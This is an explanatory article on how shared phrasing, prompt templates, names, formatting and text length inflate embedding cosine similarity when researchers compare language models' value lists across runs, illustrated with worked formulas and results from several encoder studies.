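# How shared wording, length and prompt templates inflate similarity between generated value statements

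## How value lists are generated, embedded and compared

Researchers who study the values of language models often want to know whether a model gives the same answer twice. They describe a situation to the model, ask which values bear on it, repeat the question, and compare the two lists. Counting identical words would miss much of the agreement, because one list may contain "honesty" where the other has "truthfulness". A common remedy is to turn each statement into an embedding, a vector of numbers, and to count two statements as the same value when their vectors have high cosine similarity, meaning that they point in nearly the same direction.

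Value statements generated from one prompt also share phrasing, length, layout and topic, any of which can raise their cosine similarity regardless of the values they name. A comparison may then suggest that the values are stable when only the writing style was. No published study appears to have measured this full effect on value lists. Most of the relevant numbers come from other kinds of text, such as Reddit comments, answers to open-ended prompts and themes in customer feedback. They are decent evidence that these shared features can raise similarity, but weaker evidence of how much they do so in value lists.

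### From a situation to a list

A comparison starts with a situation, such as telling a lie to protect a friend's feelings, usually described in a phrase or a short paragraph. The researcher then uses an elicitation prompt to ask the model for the relevant values. Using that prompt once on one situation is called a run, and each run produces one value list. Each entry in the list is a value statement, which may be a label, a phrase or a full sentence. Two runs of the same prompt seldom produce identical lists, because models choose their words partly at random. Bagal, Ganta and Chellingi (2026) point out in *Same Feedback, Different Answer* that hosted models can respond differently to identical requests even at settings meant to prevent this.

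The elicitation prompt also determines much of a statement's surface form, which is how it is written rather than the value it names. Two published prompts are near opposite ends of the range.

Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Value Kaleidoscope*, prompted GPT-4 with 31,000 situations and collected 218,000 values, rights and duties, an average of about seven per situation. They defined the three categories in the prompt and told GPT-4 to explain in one to three sentences how each item relates to the situation. GPT-4 had to end each entry with a tag in square brackets (supports, opposes or either), and duties got a further tag, perfect or imperfect. A template put a heading above each category and laid out each entry as a hyphen, the item's name, a colon, the explanation and the tag.

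One sample in their appendix, for the situation of asking an AI for advice about ethical problems, lists ethical decision-making, wisdom, autonomy and truth-seeking as values. All four explanations contain "AI" and "advice", and the sample's three duties all begin with "Duty to". The entry for autonomy has a one-word name and a 21-word explanation.

In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic gave a Claude model transcripts of real conversations and had it name the values that the assistant expressed in each. The prompt limits each value to one to four words and requires a comma-separated list with no explanation; the model reasons in a separate block beforehand. For a conversation about whether currency trading is forbidden under Islamic law, the model answered "epistemic humility, religious respect, neutrality, deference to expertise". The method found 3,307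 distinct values across some 308,000 conversations. In *Growth First, Care Second?*, Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026) applied the approach to dilemmas from Reddit. They kept the limit of one to four words per value but asked for the single dominant value behind each of two options.

"Autonomy" can be embedded as a single word or as the start of a sentence about AI advice. The researcher has some control over this, because the raw output must first be split into statements. A comma-separated list is split at the commas. Sorensen and colleagues used pattern-matching rules to separate names, explanations and tags, so they could embed either the name alone or the whole entry. The same pair of values may get different similarity scores in the two versions.

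### From two lists to one number

The three value projects embed their statements to group them or remove duplicates. Huang and colleagues and Chen and colleagues cluster the labels into broader categories. Sorensen and colleagues built a smaller model that overgenerates 100 candidates for a situation, and their system drops any candidate whose word overlap or cosine similarity with an accepted item is too high. They tuned the cosine cut-off separately for values, rights and duties. These steps all test whether two statements name the same thing, but none compares two runs.

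Bagal and colleagues describe that step in detail for a different subject, customer feedback. They asked models to summarize the feedback into named themes, requested ten runs of each question in most of their experiments, and measured how much the themes changed between runs. They embedded only the theme names, not the summaries, because a summary may change while the category stays the same. They excluded pairs with a cosine similarity below 0.82, then looked for the one-to-one assignment with the most matches, breaking ties by total similarity. The one-to-one rule prevents a broad theme in one run from being matched to several narrow ones in the other.

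The same procedure applies to values. The following example uses invented lists and cosines for the lie that protects a friend's feelings. Two statements count as the same value if their cosine is at least 0.70, the match threshold.

| Run 1 \ Run 2 | truthfulness | compassion | trust | integrity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| honesty | 0.86 | 0.48 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| friend's well-being | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
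| loyalty | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| kindness | 0.47 | 0.83 | 0.52 | 0.50 |

Four pairs reach the threshold. Honesty appears in two of them, but each value can be matched only once, so honesty is matched with truthfulness, which gives the higher total. Kindness is matched with compassion, and loyalty with trust. Three of the four values in the first list are matched, so run-to-run agreement, the share of one run's values that are matched in the other's list, is 0.75.

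Small changes in method change this figure considerably. Raising the threshold to 0.72 leaves loyalty without a match and lowers agreement to 0.50. Dropping the one-to-one rule means that integrity and truthfulness can both match honesty, so every value in the second list has a match and agreement counted from that list is 1.00. Many readers would also deny that loyalty and trust are the same value. Their similarity score of 0.71 doesn't settle this, and a reader who sees only the final 0.75 can't tell that the match is open to dispute.

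When lists differ in length, the share of matched values depends on which list supplies the denominator. Bagal and colleagues avoid this choice by dividing twice the number of matches by the combined length of the lists, and they report one minus that figure as "theme churn". With Claude Opus 4.8 and 1,000 feedback records, churn between ordinary runs averaged 0.765, which means an overlap of only about 0.24, so a pipeline of this kind can produce low similarity. They state that they measure stability and do not claim that the stable answers are right.

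Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, compared whole responses without first splitting the lists into items. They asked eight models for the morally relevant features of 1,000 cases, repeated the question with irrelevant noise added to each case, and measured the semantic similarity of each pair of responses. The noise often changed how many features a model listed, yet similarity stayed above a threshold they had calibrated beforehand. A single score for a pair of responses can stay high when an item drops out, and it doesn't show which item is missing.

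Other studies compute cosines but do not use them to decide whether two statements match. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) first uses cosines to shortlist pairs of criteria, one written by people and one by a model. A language model then reads each shortlisted pair in context and labels it matched, nearby or none. After that, the paper uses cosines again only to sort the pairs labelled matched or nearby into bins. This design tolerates inflated cosines much better than a plain threshold does, because false candidates on the shortlist do no harm as long as the language model rejects them. A plain threshold has no later check, so anything that raises the cosine feeds directly into the measured agreement.

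### Cosine similarity and the shared component

An encoder is the model that turns a text into an embedding. The result is a long list of numbers, which one can picture as an arrow starting at the origin. For two arrows x and y,

cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (|x| |y|)

where x · y, the dot product, multiplies matching coordinates and adds up the results, and |x| is the arrow's length. Take the two-number vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3). Their dot product is 12 + 12 = 24, each has length 5, and the cosine is 24/25, or 0.96. The cosine is 1 when two arrows point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposed. Doubling (3, 4) to (6, 8) changes nothing, because the division removes the arrow's length. (That length has no fixed relation to how long the text is, which is a separate matter.) It is usual to rescale all embeddings to length 1 at the outset, after which the cosine is simply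 the dot product.

Now suppose that all the statements in a set have some part of their embeddings in common. This is the shared component. It may come from a repeated phrase, from the situation that every statement discusses, or from a habit of the encoder that affects any text whatever. To see what it does, write two unit embeddings as

x₁ = √a · c + √(1 − a) · p₁

x₂ = √a · c + √(1 − a) · p₂

Here c is a unit vector in the common direction, and p₁ and p₂ are unit vectors, both perpendicular to c, for the content of each statement. The number a, between 0 and 1, is the share of each embedding's squared length that lies along c. The square roots keep each embedding at length 1, since a + (1 − a) = 1.

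Multiplying the two expressions out gives four products. The common direction times itself contributes a. The two cross products, c with p₁ and c with p₂, are zero because the vectors are perpendicular. The content vectors contribute (1 − a) times their own cosine. So

cos(x₁, x₂) = a + (1 − a) · cos(p₁, p₂)

Suppose, for illustration, that a = 0.6. Two statements with unrelated content (a content cosine of 0) then score 0.60, and two faintly related statements (a content cosine of 0.25) score 0.70. A researcher using a threshold of 0.70 would record the second pair as the same value.

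The formula raises the lowest scores and compresses the range. A difference of 0.25 in content has shrunk to 0.10 in the observed score, so modest noise in the embeddings can now move a pair across the threshold. If every statement has the same a, the pairs keep their order, and a researcher who only ranks them loses little. But a fixed threshold becomes easier to pass, because a pair needs a content cosine of only (t − a)/(1 − a) to reach an observed cosine of t.

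Even the ranking of pairs by cosine can be wrong when the size of the shared component varies between statements. If x₁ carries a share a and x₂ a share b, the cosine becomes √(ab) + √((1 − a)(1 − b)) · cos(p₁, p₂). In another constructed case, two statements with unrelated content and a share of 0.8 each score 0.80, while two statements with a content cosine of 0.5 and a share of 0.2 each score only 0.60. Something like this could plausibly happen when a list mixes bare labels with full sentences.

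This model is simplified, because encoders do not add form and content separately. The words around "autonomy" change how the encoder represents "autonomy" itself, so c and p cannot be cleanly separated. Not everything in c is an error, because statements about one lie to one friend share a topic, and researchers sometimes want to include that topic in the comparison. The number a is best read as the total of everything common to the set, and it does not show how much of that total came from formatting.

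For a whole set of statements there is an exact result that needs none of these assumptions. Let x₁ to xₙ be any n unit vectors and let s be their sum. The product s · s contains every vector paired with every vector. Of these products, n pair a vector with itself and equal 1 each. The remaining n(n − 1) are the cosines between different statements. Hence

mean pairwise cosine = (s · s − n) / (n(n − 1))

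*Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (Liu and Shu, 2026) uses this identity to show that, for large n, the average cosine is almost exactly the squared length of the set's mean vector, s/n. Vectors that scatter in all directions cancel when added, so their mean is short. Any component that all the vectors share stays in the mean and raises the average cosine, whatever its source.

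The mean pairwise cosine of a list of unit-length embeddings is close to the squared length of their mean vector, but the difference matters for short lists. If the mean vector of eight statements has a squared length of 0.65, their mean pairwise cosine is (8 × 0.65 − 1)/7, or 0.60. With a thousand statements, the difference falls below 0.001. Calculating the mean cosine from the mean vector is also faster, since one sum replaces what would be millions of separate comparisons in larger lists.

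### Unrelated texts under different encoders

Many encoders give even unrelated texts a similarity score well above 0, because their embeddings crowd into a narrow cone around one direction and any two of them form a small angle. This unevenness is called anisotropy. If the embeddings were spread evenly, unrelated texts would score about 0, since random directions in a space of several hundred dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular. In the formula above, anisotropy makes the value of *a* large even before the prompt has any effect.

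Liu and Shu measured this on a sample of 915,225 comments from two political forums on Reddit, using three encoders. One was DeBERTa, a general-purpose language encoder that was not trained to judge sentence similarity. They averaged its word-level vectors to get one vector per comment. The other two, BGE and mpnet, are built for sentence similarity. Liu and Shu then repeated the measurement on 575,000 answers from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange. The last column of the table is calculated from the simplified formula, using the Reddit figure for *a*, rather than measured.

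| Encoder | Mean cosine of random pairs, Reddit | Same, Stack Exchange | Share of squared length on the leading direction, Reddit | Content cosine needed to score 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.924 | 0.93 | 92.5% | none: every pair passes |
| BGE | 0.520 | 0.48 | 52.5% | 0.38 |
| mpnet | 0.111 | 0.02 | 12.6% | 0.66 |

A cosine of 0.924 corresponds to an angle of about 22 degrees, and 0.111 to about 84. These comments come from two forums on one broad subject, so the pairs are not strictly unrelated. The Stack Exchange answers come from sites on subjects as different as Unix and philosophy, and the ranking is the same for those answers.

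The fourth column gives the simplified model some support. For unit vectors, the share of squared length on the leading direction corresponds to a, and if the remaining content is unrelated on average, the mean cosine of random pairs should be close to that share. It is close for all three encoders, especially DeBERTa and BGE. Liu and Shu also split the average cosine exactly into contributions from separate directions. The leading direction contributed 99.9 percent of the average under DeBERTa, 99.4 percent under BGE and 94.4 percent under mpnet. Treating the shared component as a single direction is therefore a better approximation than it looks, at least for these texts.

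Other encoders behave like DeBERTa. In *MoganBert-TR* (2026), a paper on a Turkish encoder, random pairs from a set of 400 sentences have average similarities between 0.78 and 0.98 across four encoders trained, like many general-purpose ones, to fill in hidden words. Sentence encoders counter this with contrastive training, which pulls texts of similar meaning together and pushes others apart. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) ranks nineteen encoders by how much of their variance lies in a single dimension, and most of the contrastively trained ones are at the well-spread end. But E5-Mistral, also contrastively trained, is among the encoders with more concentrated variance, while multilingual BERT, a base model without such training, is among the well-spread ones. The training method often indicates how spread out an encoder's embeddings are, but there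 are exceptions.

A match threshold chosen for one encoder therefore won't necessarily work for another. In an experiment on factual questions, *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (2026) kept the generated answers and a threshold of 0.7 fixed and changed only the encoder. The match rate differed by less than three percentage points between mpnet and MiniLM-L12, a small encoder. The threshold was too permissive with the larger bge-large-en-v1.5, and with e5-large-v2 every answer counted as a match.

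*Automated Motif Indexing on the Arabian Nights* (2026) used five encoders to find sentences that express a given folklore motif. Each encoder had its own threshold, set midway between the average cosine of true examples and that of false ones. The thresholds were 0.25 for Nvidia's encoder, 0.32 for Jina's, 0.46 for Google's Gemini model, 0.73 for Mistral's and 0.77 for sentence-T5. On this task, a cosine of 0.5 would therefore be a clear match with Nvidia's encoder but well short of a match with sentence-T5. Even with fitted thresholds, the best encoder reached an F₁ score, a combined measure of precision and recall, of only 0.65.

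A raw cosine of 0.75 between two value statements therefore means little unless we know which encoder produced it and what that encoder gives for unrelated texts. All three value projects described above used mpnet, which had by far the lowest random-pair score in Liu and Shu's comparison. But that score is for Reddit comments drawn at random, so it is not a good baseline for two value statements from the same prompt. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) reports a median cosine of about 0.11 for answers to different prompts and about 0.72 for answers that express different ideas under the same prompt, using the same encoder for both.

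## Shared phrasing, boilerplate and list formatting

An elicitation prompt can make every statement in a list repeat the same boilerplate, sentence pattern and layout (numbering, bullets, headers and bold type). Boilerplate is stock wording that comes from the prompt or the model's habits. For example, every statement might begin with "This action upholds the value of" and then name a different value. The sentence pattern, or grammatical structure, can stay the same even when the words change.

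These features usually occur together, so a real value list seldom shows which of them raised a similarity score. The experiments below separate their effects better, but none used value statements.

### Two values in one frame

The table compares the invented statement "This action upholds the value of honesty" with four other invented statements. The last column gives the cosine between the two texts' vectors of word counts, a crude measure that needs no encoder.

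| Compared statement | Value | Sentence pattern | Words shared | Word-count cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This action upholds the value of loyalty | different | same | 6 of 7 | 0.86 |
| That choice defends the principle of loyalty | different | same | 2 of 7 | 0.29 |
| Honesty matters between friends | same | different | 1 of 4 | 0.19 |
| Friends deserve the truth | same | different | 1 of 4 | 0.19 |

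The loyalty statement in the same frame scores 0.86, although it names a different value. "Friends deserve the truth" expresses the same value as the original but shares only the word "the" with it.

An encoder splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a vector for each token that also depends on the tokens around it. Many encoders then average these vectors into one. If every word had a fixed vector perpendicular to all the others, the averaged vectors would have the same cosine as the word counts, and the two statements in the shared frame would score 0.86.

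Real encoders can produce a higher or lower score than this figure. Training for sentence similarity can lead an encoder to give "honesty" more weight than "of", which lowers the score, while the related meanings of "honesty" and "loyalty" raise it. Either way, the six frame words go into both averages and add to the shared component described earlier.

Sentence structure affects the embedding less directly. Each token's vector depends on its neighbours, so it can carry some information about the token's grammatical role. Two sentences with the same structure may therefore have closer embeddings even when they share few words.

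Formatting marks are tokens, so a hyphen, a digit or a pair of asterisks gets its own vector, which is averaged with the word vectors. These marks matter only if the researcher embeds them. Splitting a comma-separated list into items, for example, removes the commas.

### Changing the meaning and keeping the words

The most direct evidence on wording comes from experiments that change what a sentence means while keeping most of its words. In *How Small Transformation Expose the Weakness of Semantic Similarity Measures*, Nikiema, Djiré and colleagues (2025) took short descriptions of programming tasks from Stack Overflow and used an automatic tool to replace words with synonyms or antonyms, add or remove negations, shuffle the word order, or translate the text into French. They measured how similar each edited description was to its original, and how similar unrelated descriptions were to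 each other.

The table gives average scores for two of the encoders. The first column of numbers shows TF-IDF similarity, the cosine between word counts with extra weight on rare words.

| Compared with the original | Word overlap (TF-IDF) | mpnet | OpenAI text-embedding-3-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | 0.37 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Negation added or removed | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Antonyms | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
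| Same words, shuffled | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| French translation | 0.13 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Unrelated description | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

With mpnet, negated descriptions scored as more similar to the original than descriptions reworded with synonyms did, and they also shared far more words with it. MiniLM and the Universal Sentence Encoder ranked the two in the same order. At a match threshold of 0.70, the average negated and antonym texts would both count as matches under mpnet, but the average French translation would not. Unrelated descriptions scored close to 0, so these high scores don't come from the encoder placing all texts close together.

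The OpenAI encoder gave French translations 0.80, the highest score in its column, so texts evidently don't need to share many words to score high with it. Even so, it scored negated texts almost the same as texts with synonyms.

Shared topic, rather than shared wording, could explain part of this similarity. A request to sort a list and a request not to sort it are both about sorting lists, and antonyms usually belong to the same subject. The experiment shows that these encoders barely separate agreement from opposition when most of the words stay the same, but it can't show how much of the score comes from the words alone. GPT-4o did detect the difference in meaning when asked to rate the pairs from 0 to 1, giving synonyms 0.72, negations 0.29 and antonyms 0.25. Using Euclidean distance instead of cosine made almost no difference to the text results, so the problem lies in the embeddings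 rather than in the choice of cosine.

A stricter test makes the encoder choose between a true paraphrase of a sentence and an altered version of it. Li, Michail and colleagues (2025) built about 13,000 such cases in *Sentence Smith*. Their system converts a sentence into a graph of who does what to whom, changes one element, and turns the graph back into a sentence. For the original "But you need to get somebody like Warren to do it", the altered version has "don't need" and keeps nearly everything else, while the true paraphrase is "You should find someone similar to Warren to handle it".

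Li and colleagues kept an altered sentence only if a separate model was over 90 percent confident that it contradicted the original. Two people checked a sample of 200 pairs and found a real change of meaning in 98 to 100 percent of them. The team then counted how often an encoder scored the altered sentence at least as close to the original as the paraphrase:

| Alteration | Share of cases in which the altered sentence scored at least as high |
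|---|---|
| A word replaced with its antonym | 31% |
| Negation | 29% |
| Two roles swapped, such as biter and bitten | 21% |
| A detail removed | 10% |
| A word replaced with a broader term | 9% |

Encoders got most cases right, even when the altered sentence kept nearly all the original words. In a value list, a shared sentence frame may often raise a false match's score without pushing it above a true match's, though both scores can still pass a fixed threshold.

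The errors were more common when the true paraphrase used different words from the original. Li and colleagues drew their paraphrases from two collections. In one, paraphrases share most of their words with the originals, and the average word-count similarity is 0.9. ChatGPT wrote the other, where the average is 0.4. All 29 encoders did worse on the ChatGPT collection. On a combined accuracy score with a maximum of 1, mpnet fell from 0.90 to 0.69, and even the best encoder, sentence-t5-large, fell from 0.95 to 0.80.

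The collections differ in more than word overlap, so wording may not explain the whole drop. But the harder cases resemble the invented example above, where "Friends deserve the truth" competes with a loyalty statement that copies the original's sentence frame.

### Shared names and stock openings

Statements about the same situation also tend to mention the same people and things, as the explanations about AI advice did. Changing the names is a useful test of this repetition because it often leaves the plot intact.

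Manchanda and Shivaswamy (2025), in *What is in a name?*, first tested encoders on three very short stories. In the original, Alejandro examines an injured bird and feeds it. The second has the same plot but different wording and a man called Jelani. In the third, Alejandro hunts the bird and eats it. Eighteen of nineteen encoders placed this story closer to the original than Jelani's. The shared name may not fully explain the result, since the two Alejandro stories also share "the injured bird" and "food", where Jelani's has "the wounded bird" and "a meal".

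Their larger experiment avoids that problem. They took plot summaries of films, averaging about 117 words, and made 20 versions of each by randomly replacing the names of people and countries. Everything else stayed the same, so any fall in cosine below 1 comes from the names. The average cosine between versions was 0.77 with mpnet, 0.68 with an encoder built for search, and 0.92 with e5-large-v2. Summaries of books gave nearly the same results.

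A fall of 0.08 may be substantial for e5-large-v2 because, as the factual-question experiment suggested, its scores seem to occupy a narrow range near the top of the scale. Its high figure therefore doesn't show that it is immune.

If different names reduce the similarity between texts this much, shared names presumably increase it. Suppose a model lists values for a story about Anna and her sister, and mentions both women in every explanation. The shared names would then make an explanation of honesty more similar to one of loyalty, without helping to tell the two values apart. The size of this effect in a single sentence is unclear, since the film summaries were much longer and contained about eight characters and countries each.

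The position of boilerplate may matter as well as its repetition. Boilerplate often comes at the beginning of a statement, and earlier tests found that encoders gave extra weight to the beginning of a document. In *Quantifying Positional Biases in Text Embedding Models*, Lee, Goel and Ramchandran (2024) inserted meaningless filler into essays, reviews, Reddit posts and other documents, then compared each altered document with its original. The size of the effect depended on how the encoder represents word order. The figures below are for filler that makes up 20 percent of the total.

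| How the encoder represents position | Cosine with filler at the start | Cosine with filler at the end |
|---|---|---|
| A separate vector for each position | 0.885 | 0.963 |
| Rotation of the token vectors (RoPE) | 0.819 | 0.968 |
| A penalty for distance between tokens (ALiBi) | 0.981 | 0.999 |

Lee and colleagues also approximated each document's embedding as a weighted sum of its sentences' embeddings. Earlier sentences tended to get larger weights. This remained true after the researchers shuffled the sentences, so it wasn't simply because writers put their main points first. The correlation between position and weight was weak, however, ranging from −0.08 to −0.13.

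Lee and colleagues suspect that encoders favor the start of a text because training cuts long texts off at the end, which gives encoders more practice with early positions. If they are right, there is little reason to expect a stock opening to count for more than the value name that follows it in a single seven-word statement, where every position is early. The bias is a more plausible concern when a researcher embeds a whole list as one text and every list begins with the same introductory sentence.

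### Sentence pattern apart from wording

Showing that grammar raises similarity on its own is harder, because sentences with the same pattern often share words too. As a rough comparison, the shuffled descriptions in the experiment by Nikiema and colleagues kept every word but lost the original order, and mpnet still scored them at 0.81. Identical texts score 1, so shuffling lowered the score by about 0.19. Not all of that drop is due to grammar, since shuffling also garbles the meaning.

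*Syntactic Parallelism as Semantic Feature*, an independent study that has not been peer-reviewed, tries to measure the effect of sentence pattern in early Buddhist texts. It builds on work by Hewitt and Manning, who showed in 2019 that the grammatical structure of a sentence can be recovered from the vectors that language encoders compute for its words. If those vectors contain grammatical information, their average may retain some of it.

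The study compared passages about 14 terms. Six occur in formulaic lists, such as an enumeration of the parts of the body, and eight in ordinary narrative. The study used two encoders and ran one of them both with and without an added instruction. Across these three setups, cosine similarities between formulaic passages averaged 0.059 to 0.090 higher than between narrative passages. The study then reshuffled the group labels to estimate how often chance would produce so large a gap, which gave p-values of 0.038, 0.003 and 0.066.

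These figures are poor evidence that grammar is a separate cause. According to the study, some formulaic passages also repeat one another's words. For example, the list of body parts recurs verbatim in a passage about the earth element. The subjects also differ, since the formulaic terms mostly concern the body and the elements, while the narrative ones range from trees to kings. The sample size is also inconsistent. Six terms with three passages each should give 18 formulaic passages, but the figure in the description of one statistical test is only 6.

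### Grammar and layout in whole responses

Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) made a much larger comparison of wording, grammar and layout in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*. They took 500 pairs of responses, each pair answering the same open-ended prompt. They embedded each whole response, including its formatting marks, and computed the cosine similarity for each pair. They also measured how alike the two responses were in about two dozen other respects, then checked which of these were associated with a high cosine.

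They also recruited eight people to rate the similarity of 90 pairs on a five-point scale, with three people rating each pair. The raters first gave an overall judgment. A day later, they rated the same pairs separately for meaning (what the responses say) and form (how the responses are written).

The table gives Spearman correlations, which are 1 when two measures rank the pairs in the same order and about 0 when the rankings are unrelated. The three encoder columns use the 500 pairs, and the two human-rating columns use the 90.

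| What the two responses have in common | Qwen3 cosine | Jina cosine | QZhou cosine | Rated meaning | Rated form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sequences (BLEU) | 0.633 | 0.559 | 0.482 | 0.538 | 0.325 |
| Mix of nouns, verbs and other word classes | 0.535 | 0.621 | 0.483 | 0.291 | 0.274 |
| Mix of grammatical relations, such as subject and object | 0.529 | 0.621 | 0.526 | 0.377 | 0.175 |
| Paragraphs per 100 words | 0.392 | 0.414 | 0.321 | 0.227 | 0.388 |
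| Use of lists | 0.139 | 0.057 | 0.065 | 0.161 | 0.590 |
| Use of headers | −0.020 | −0.016 | −0.032 | 0.108 | 0.389 |
| A conversational opener, such as "Certainly!" | −0.036 | −0.060 | −0.009 | 0.031 | −0.007 |

Responses with similar wording and grammar tended to have high cosine similarity under all three encoders. Lists and headers had little or no correlation with cosine similarity. The correlation for lists was statistically significant only with Qwen3, where it was 0.139. Bold and italic type also had weak correlations, below 0.2 with every encoder. Paragraph density was the only layout feature with a stronger correlation, at 0.32 to 0.41.

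The opener result is some evidence against the worry that stock openings inflate similarity, at least in long responses. But the measure records only whether both responses have an opener or both lack one. Two different openers count as agreement, so the measure can't show the effect of repeating the same words.

The human raters responded to layout quite differently from the encoders. Their ratings of form correlated most strongly with the use of lists, at 0.590. Qwen3 cosine similarity correlated with the ratings of form at only 0.140, too weakly to rule out chance, and with the ratings of meaning at 0.417.

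One pair of answers explains what a linear graph is. The longer answer has headers and sections on properties and applications, while the other is brief and has no headers. Raters gave the pair an average of 1 out of 5 for form and 3 for meaning, but its cosine similarity was still high, at 0.852, despite the difference in layout.

The human figures should be read with some caution. Qiu and colleagues edited some of the 90 pairs to vary headers, bullets, openings and closings, which may have made layout more prominent than in ordinary responses. The raters also agreed much less about meaning (0.33, where 1 is perfect agreement) than about form (0.61). This disagreement limits how strongly any measure can correlate with the meaning ratings.

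Three further pairs suggest that layout can affect how people judge overall similarity. Qiu and colleagues took pairs of responses with dissimilar content and added headers, bullets, emphasis, an opener and a closing phrase to both responses. Raters scored these pairs lower for meaning than ordinary low-similarity pairs, but the same or slightly higher for overall similarity. Although three pairs can't establish much, they are a reason to remove formatting before asking people whether two value statements match.

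The correlations with grammar don't show that similar grammar causes a high cosine. Two responses that make the same points will often use similar constructions, so shared content could produce both. The human ratings fit this explanation, since pairs that people judged closer in meaning also tended to have more similar grammar.

The evidence that shared wording inflates similarity is the strongest because it comes from experiments in which researchers changed the meaning of texts but kept most of the words, and the cosine similarity stayed high. The evidence for grammar is mainly correlational, and for most kinds of layout even the correlations are weak.

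Layout could still matter more in value lists than in the responses that Qiu and colleagues studied. Formatting marks are a tiny fraction of the tokens in an answer of several hundred words, but they may be the majority in a one-word label with a number and bold type. A researcher can easily test this by embedding the same labels with and without the marks. Any difference in cosine similarity must come from the layout, because nothing else changes.

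## Text length

Text length can affect the cosine similarity of two value statements in two ways. Longer texts may be more similar to each other regardless of content, so two 40-word explanations would score higher than two one-word labels (the level effect). Texts of similar length may also score higher than a short text paired with a long one (the matching effect).

The level effect makes long statements more likely to pass a fixed match threshold. The matching effect could hide real agreement when one run gives labels and the next gives explanations. The evidence for the level effect is much better, although the effect's size and even its direction depend on the encoder. None of the evidence for either effect comes from value statements.

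### The same comments at different lengths

Long texts usually differ from short ones in subject and author as well as length. Liu and Shu controlled for this by cutting the same 20,000 Reddit comments, each at least 150 words long, to their first 10, 20, 40, 80 and 150 words. At each length, they calculated the mean cosine similarity between different comments.

With DeBERTa, the mean rose at every step, from 0.904 at ten words to 0.968 at 150. With BGE, it went from 0.452 to 0.612. With mpnet, it stayed between 0.125 and 0.151 and showed no steady trend.

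DeBERTa's rise of 0.064 looks small only because its scores start close to 1. In an earlier study of the same forums, Liu interpreted a rise of just 0.0081 as a sign that conservative commenters were becoming more alike. BGE's rise matters more for a match threshold. If we treat the mean cosine as the shared component *a* in the earlier formula, two ten-word comments need a content cosine of 0.45 to score 0.70, while two 150-word comments need only 0.23.

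The test holds authors and topics constant, but not content. The first ten words of a comment often contain only part of a thought, and the next 140 add new points, so the rise may come partly from the added content rather than from length itself.

Comments that people wrote at different lengths show the same pattern. With DeBERTa, the average similarity of random pairs was 0.879 when both comments had fewer than 15 words and 0.970 when both had more than 120. The comments in each pair were similar in length, so the matching effect can't explain the gap. Pairs of short comments also scored lower than a typical pair of mixed lengths, which scored 0.924 in the earlier comparison of encoders.

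The results were less uniform on Stack Exchange, where Liu and Shu shortened 5,000 long answers. DeBERTa's mean similarity again rose, from 0.902 at ten words to 0.955 at full length. BGE's mean, which had risen a lot on Reddit, barely changed, and mpnet's fell as answers grew to about 40 words. A researcher therefore can't predict the effect of length from the encoder alone.

### Why averaging brings long texts together

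Longer Reddit comments tended to lie closer to the collection's average direction. A comment's cosine with that direction correlated with the logarithm of its length at 0.52 for DeBERTa and 0.60 for BGE. In the earlier formula, this means that longer comments tended to have a larger shared component.

Averaging word vectors can produce this pattern. In a constructed model, each word's vector is the sum of three perpendicular parts: one common to all texts, one that carries the meaning of the word's text, and one specific to the word. Every word in a text shares the first two parts, so averaging preserves them. The word-specific parts point in different directions and largely cancel out, so the squared length of their average is inversely proportional to the number of words.

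Suppose the common part and the meaning each have a squared length of 1, and the word-specific part has a squared length of 8. The average of n words then has a squared length of 2 + 8/n. For texts of n and m words with unrelated meanings, only the common parts overlap, so

cosine = 1 / √((2 + 8/n)(2 + 8/m))

If the two texts have the same meaning, the numerator is 2. The formula gives these invented scores:

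| Lengths of the two statements, in words | Different values | Same value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 10 and 10 | 0.36 | 0.71 |
| 40 and 40 | 0.45 | 0.91 |
| 1 and 40 | 0.21 | 0.43 |
| 10 and 40 | 0.40 | 0.81 |

No single threshold works for every row. A threshold of 0.44 would match two 40-word explanations of different values but reject a label and an explanation for the same value.

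In the model, similarity depends on how long the two texts are, but matching their lengths has no additional effect. A one-word label paired with a 40-word explanation scores between a pair of labels and a pair of explanations. The scores for labels are probably lower than real encoders would give, because a single word such as "honesty" carries the statement's whole meaning. The model is therefore useful for showing how similarity varies with length, but not for estimating actual scores.

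It also suggests why the level effect differs between encoders. As texts get longer, the score for unrelated pairs approaches a ceiling, which depends on how large the common part is relative to the part that carries meaning. An encoder with a small common part, such as mpnet, has a low ceiling, so its scores for unrelated pairs can rise only a little.

The effect of length also depends on how spread out the word vectors are. *Why Mean Pooling Works* (Hara, Kurita and colleagues, 2026) studied how much information about a text's tokens is lost when their vectors are averaged. Most of the contrastively trained encoders tested lost less than their base models, which the paper attributes to token vectors lying close together within each text. In the constructed model, that would mean a smaller word-specific part and therefore a smaller change with length. But BGE is also contrastively trained,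 and its scores rose considerably on Reddit, so contrastive training does not guarantee a small change.

### Copying a text onto itself

Averaging alone cannot explain every effect of length. Repeating a sentence should leave the average of its word vectors the same if the vectors themselves don't change, but a 2023 experiment showed that the vectors do change.

In *Length is a Curse and a Blessing for Document-level Semantics*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2023) trained MiniLM on pairs of questions from Quora. They then copied each test question 100 times and joined the copies into one long text.

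| Pair of questions | Cosine, original | Cosine, 100 copies |
|---|---|---|
| "what is NLP?" and "what is computer vision?" | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| "what is natural language processing?" and "what is computational linguistics?" | 0.50 | 0.63 |

Both scores rose even though the questions' meaning hadn't changed. The less related pair's score rose more, which cut the gap between the pairs from 0.44 to 0.21. Across a standard collection of sentence pairs, copying generally raised similarity with the encoder trained on questions and lowered it with the original MiniLM, before that training.

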